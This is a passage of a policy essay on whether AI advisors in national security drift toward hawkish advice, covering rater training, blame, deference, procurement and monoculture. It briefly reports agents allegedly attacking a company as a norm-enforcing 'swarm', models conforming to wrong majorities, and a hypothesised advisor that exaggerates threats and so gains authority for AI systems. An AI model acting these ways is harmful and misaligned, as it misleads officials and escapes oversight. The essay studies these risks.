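*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that the US government has already moved to buy commercial models. Developers train these models mainly for the public, and the raters in the three collections above were website visitors, paid crowdworkers and people in five countries. Officials' ratings would have to enter through a later step, such as extra training for a government version.

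In the military model with the best public description, the preference pairs that Park and colleagues added rewarded faithfulness to the source documents, not officials' approval. No public account appears to show a defense ministry training a model on its own officials' ratings. It is unclear whether ministries keep users' feedback or pass it to developers. No one seems to have published a direct study of whether training on officials' approval makes models more hawkish.

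Officials can reward hawkish models by buying them, even if they have no part in training them. Jensen and colleagues warn that military users might treat their benchmark as a buying guide and pick the models that comply most readily or choose force most often. In their tests, the model most inclined to nuclear options recommended them nearly three times as often as the least inclined model. Developers who wanted the contract might then train their next model to behave like the one officials bought.

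Officials' approval would matter most where an agency has no other way to check the advice. Officials testing a crisis advisor, for example, would have to judge it largely by whether its answers seemed sound to them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* predicts that success in tactical work would give a model's recommendations more weight elsewhere in government. Officials could then come to trust a model on questions without clear answers because it had done well on questions that have them.

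### If officials prefer restraint

The same arithmetic applies if officials prefer calmer advice. If they preferred the tougher of two equal memos only 45 percent of the time, the gap would be −0.20, and the same training would turn an even split into 12 tough memos for every 88 calm ones. The two Council on Foreign Relations researchers who tested ways to make Mistral-7B less escalatory were concerned that models might suggest escalation their users did not want. If they are right about the users, officials would rate such answers lower, and training on their approval would make a hawkish model less hawkish.

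The record of human advisors gives this some support. Ratings from military chiefs like those Richard Betts studied might teach a model to be cautious about entering a war but aggressive in fighting it. An agency that collected its ratings in peacetime exercises could fail to notice the aggression until a war started.

A ministry's raters also probably won't all have the same preferences. Suppose half of them prefer the tougher memo 65 percent of the time and the other half prefer it 35 percent of the time. The average is 50 percent, so the preference model would learn no overall preference for tougher memos. But if the model also learned who was asking, the AI advisor could learn to give each official the kind of memo they liked. Presidents have usually had both hawks and doves among their advisors, and an AI advisor trained this way would make each of them more confident in the view they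 already held.

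## Whether blame, budgets and group pressure act on AI advisors

Career and organizational pressures can make human advisors hawkish regardless of what they have read. A language model has no job to lose, no military service to enlarge and no colleagues to please, so these pressures cannot affect it the way they affect a person. They could still affect it indirectly, through the people who build, buy and consult it.

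### Blame

An analyst who expects more blame for a miss than for a false alarm will warn too often. This expectation affects the analyst before anything goes wrong. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system lacks this mechanism. When it makes a mistake, the people around it respond afterward, but the process that chose the action bears none of the consequences.

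Developers do expect blame, but it is unclear which way that pushes them. One might train a model to warn readily so that nobody could accuse the developer of missing an attack. Another might worry more about a headline saying that its model urged a strike. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) finds that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. Together, the two fears could produce a model that is quick to raise an alarm and slow to recommend force. There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has set a warning threshold for either reason.

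The official who uses the model has a clearer incentive to avoid blame. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), a position paper, argues that when technology shapes a policy decision, the developer, the office that commissioned the work and the policymaker can each blame the others. It says the decision ends up being attributed to the technology, which is part of the technology's political appeal. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a related finding that people are more attracted to an algorithmic advisor when they want to share responsibility.

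A model's advice changes the blame an official faces, and so the threshold for acting on a threat. Suppose a false alarm would do an official's career 5 units of harm and a miss 10, so the official acts when the chance of a threat passes one in three. If a model has warned of an attack, a false alarm might do only 2 units of harm, because the official can point to the warning. A miss might do 20, because there would be a record of the official ignoring it. The threshold falls to 2/22, or 9 percent. If the model has reported no danger, a false alarm might do 10 units of harm and a miss only 5, and the threshold rises to 67 percent. Blame would therefore make officials follow the model whether it warned of an attack or reported no danger, and the result would be hawkish only if the model warned too readily.

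According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's defense department requires an identifiable officer to answer for each AI-enabled function and does not let that officer transfer accountability to a technology. But an officer who must answer personally for a missed threat may go back to over-warning.

### How far officials defer to machines

The best evidence from a military group is an experiment that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

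In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which suggests that distrust is the more common error, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their count of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" may be cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

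The cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5 percent) as after human advice (6.1 percent). The advisor's reputation mattered more. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. An agency that called a crisis model "tested" because it summarized documents well could therefore give the model's strategic advice too much weight.

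The cadets' results may not apply to generals. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." Someone identifying an aircraft can also check the advice by looking at its wing, whereas an official has no similar way to check whether a rival will attack. That could make officials defer more to an AI advisor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort.

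In an online fact-checking experiment, by contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. National security officials were overconfident too in Friedman's surveys. But people in the experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so an official could check a model's answer carelessly and still overrule it.

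Ignoring a machine's output can be the hawkish mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

### Budgets

The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960 supported its own programs. An AI model receives no government funding, but the company that sells it and the office that consults it do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes arms makers and defense contractors investing in AI and partnering with AI companies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that speed up military adoption.

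The MIRV decision is a reason not to expect a vendor's interest to produce general hawkishness, because the services resisted weapons that threatened their preferred programs. An AI company gains when a government buys more AI but gains little from a naval blockade. It could also profit from arms control if inspectors used its software to analyze satellite photographs. The bias to look for is a preference for AI solutions. A tester could give the model the same evidence and costs for an AI program and a submarine program, and then for two identical AI programs from different companies. If the model consistently preferred its own developer's product, that choice would be hard to defend on the merits.

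The sponsoring office has more opportunities to influence the advice, because it writes the question, supplies the documents and decides which answer to forward. Jensen and colleagues found that models often change their recommendation from one run to the next. If a model recommends a buildup in 30 percent of runs, an office that asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.7⁵). It can then report that answer to superiors as the AI's advice. Nobody in the office has to lie, since people naturally try again when an answer looks wrong to them. A log of every query would expose the practice, which isn't visible in the final memo.

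### One model in many offices

Members of a close group may hide their doubts to keep their place in it. A model has no place in the group to protect, but agreement among staffs can mean just as little if they all consulted the same system. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 commits the government to giving national security professionals the most capable models "without delay" (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). Few companies make such models, so many offices could end up using the same one.

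Suppose five agencies each judge correctly 70 percent of the time whether a rival is preparing to attack, and their errors are independent. A president who starts at even odds and hears yes from all five should be about 99 percent sure. If all five are repeating one model's answer, the president should be only 70 percent sure. In August 1960, the forecasts of Soviet launchers for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700, and a reader could at least see from that range how uncertain the number was. Five offices using the same model might have all reported the same number, which would have hidden that uncertainty.

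Using models from different companies helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, and agencies will want the more accurate models.

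Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Random choice is too low a baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting enough to fool independent people too. Intelligence agencies have also shared mistaken beliefs without relying on computers. The right comparison is with the correlation among human analysts, which Kim and colleagues did not measure.

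Models also influence each other when they work in groups. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed each of 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time, and 6.7 percent when told to reason first. People in a comparable experiment did so 32 percent of the time. The models' rate rose to 17.4 percent when the researchers said the seven were also AI systems.

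Group pressure can be much stronger in other set-ups. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 32.6 percent of the time when facing a majority of three and 69.9 percent when facing a majority of six. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to follow group norms, according to investigations that Soffer and colleagues cite.

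Group pressure among models would strengthen whatever most of them said first, whether hawkish or not, so a small lean toward force in each model could become a large one in a group. An agency could avoid some of this by collecting each model's answer before showing it the others' answers, and by keeping those first answers on file.

### Dissent on request

A lone dissenter helps people resist a group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. Soffer and colleagues found no such effect in models. When a wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference, and a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. A system of model agents may therefore gain little from including one critic.

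Officials might also discount a model that argues the opposing case, as Johnson's circle discounted Ball. In Nemeth's experiments, assigned dissent worked less well than real dissent even when the arguments were the same, and dissent that a user requests from a model is assigned. But Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot drew people away from their first leanings even though it mostly flattered them, which suggests that a good argument can work without a sincere speaker. Nobody seems to have repeated Nemeth's comparison with a model as the dissenter.

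Unlike with Ball, an official can ask a model about the same plan a hundred times in fresh conversations, without saying who favors the plan or asking for criticism, and count how often the model objects. If it objects to this plan 80 times out of 100 and to similar plans 20 times out of 100, the objection is informative, because nobody told the model to object.

### A rival's AI program

Suppose a defense ministry asks an AI advisor whether to speed up a military AI program because a rival may be ahead.

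The estimate of the rival comes first, and the evidence for it resembles the evidence for the missile gap. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, states that China's military "has been looking to integrate" language models across its command and intelligence systems, which is evidence of intent. If the advisor's memo says that China has integrated them, or is ahead, it inflates the threat, and a reader can catch this by tracing each claim to its source. The question also encourages a yes answer. A tester could check for that with Friedman's reversed questions, asking in one conversation for the chance that the rival is ahead and in another for the chance that the ministry's own country is.

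The country's name could also change the estimate. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models' approval scores for the same policy changed with the state or bloc named as its sponsor. The name should matter little for a technical question, such as how mature a program looks from its published tests, so the ministry could describe the rival's program as an ally's and compare the two estimates. Blame could also raise the estimate if the developer had trained the model to avoid misses.

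An alarming estimate could affect AI permissions as well as spending. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that leaders who feel more threatened will give AI systems riskier permissions, such as control over more actions. The hypothesis is untested. If it is right, an AI advisor that exaggerated a rival's lead could cause leaders to give systems like itself more authority, even if no one intended that.

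The sponsoring office can then shape the list of options by asking only how fast to go. NSC-68 left negotiation off its list, and a memo on AI could leave out a mutual limit, a slower program with more testing, or AI for defensive uses alone. It could also omit the costs of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI could threaten an opponent's command and control, and that no methods yet exist for managing AI more advanced than people comparable to those the superpowers developed for managing the risk of nuclear war. To see whether the office or the model narrowed the list, a tester could remove the office's wording, ask the model for options without giving it a menu, and count how often each option appears over many runs.

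The memo's tone can hide what it recommends. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* reports that in the simulated crisis over Greenland, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes explained coercive choices in cooperative language, inviting dialogue while keeping unilateral action available. The models also became more coercive when the crisis was described as a live opportunity, and a claim that the lead is slipping away has a similar urgency. The ministry could have one reader score the recommended action and another score the prose. It could also check whether the recommended action changes when the evidence stays the same but the wording changes from "ahead" to "level with us."

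Finally, these pressures can act on the reviewer, who may approve the memo because disagreeing with it is risky. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests written reasons for the most important decisions and random audits to find officials who approve AI recommendations too fast to have checked them. Organizers of an exercise could also plant known errors in some memos, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft, to see how many the reviewers catch.

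Reviewers may not all want to race for AI leadership, either. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals, which Mauro (2026) also covers in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such risks, and the 111 respondents may not represent the officials who sign memos. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers would be hawkish and approve a hawkish model's advice.

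### Borrowing from the science advisors

A ministry could give a model some of the advantages of the physicists who argued for restraint. Independence from a weapon's sponsors depends partly on who pays, so an office with no stake in the program could host the model, write its questions and choose its documents. Independence is harder to get when the advice is about AI, because whoever built the model belongs to the industry that would get the contracts, much as Teller's laboratory depended on new bombs. Using an open model that the ministry runs itself would reduce this problem but not remove it.

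*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with countries' votes at the United Nations and found that a model from a domestic firm need not share its government's positions. That could be useful for independent analysis, but a ministry would have to test whether a model's positions differ from the government's rather than assume they do.

Technical skepticism is easier for an AI to supply. The scientists were most useful on narrow questions, such as whether a radar could tell a warhead from a decoy. A model could be used to assess from the program's test results whether the system performed as its sponsor claimed, and engineers could check the answer. Giving a minister direct access to advice is even easier, since the minister can type a question without going through a staff. But Johnson met his scientists and still overruled them, and a minister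 can ignore a model's answer too.

The moral objection that Fermi and Rabi made to the hydrogen bomb is harder to reproduce in an AI advisor. A developer or an agency can instruct a model to state the likely harm to civilians in every memo, but another office can delete the instruction. Truman could ignore Rabi's objection, but he had no comparable way to remove it.

The scientists lost the argument over missile defense inside the government, then took their case to Congress, which controlled the money. A model cannot decide to testify, but Congress could ask the same model the same questions with the same documents and compare its answers with the memo the ministry received, if the law gave Congress access to the documents and the query log.
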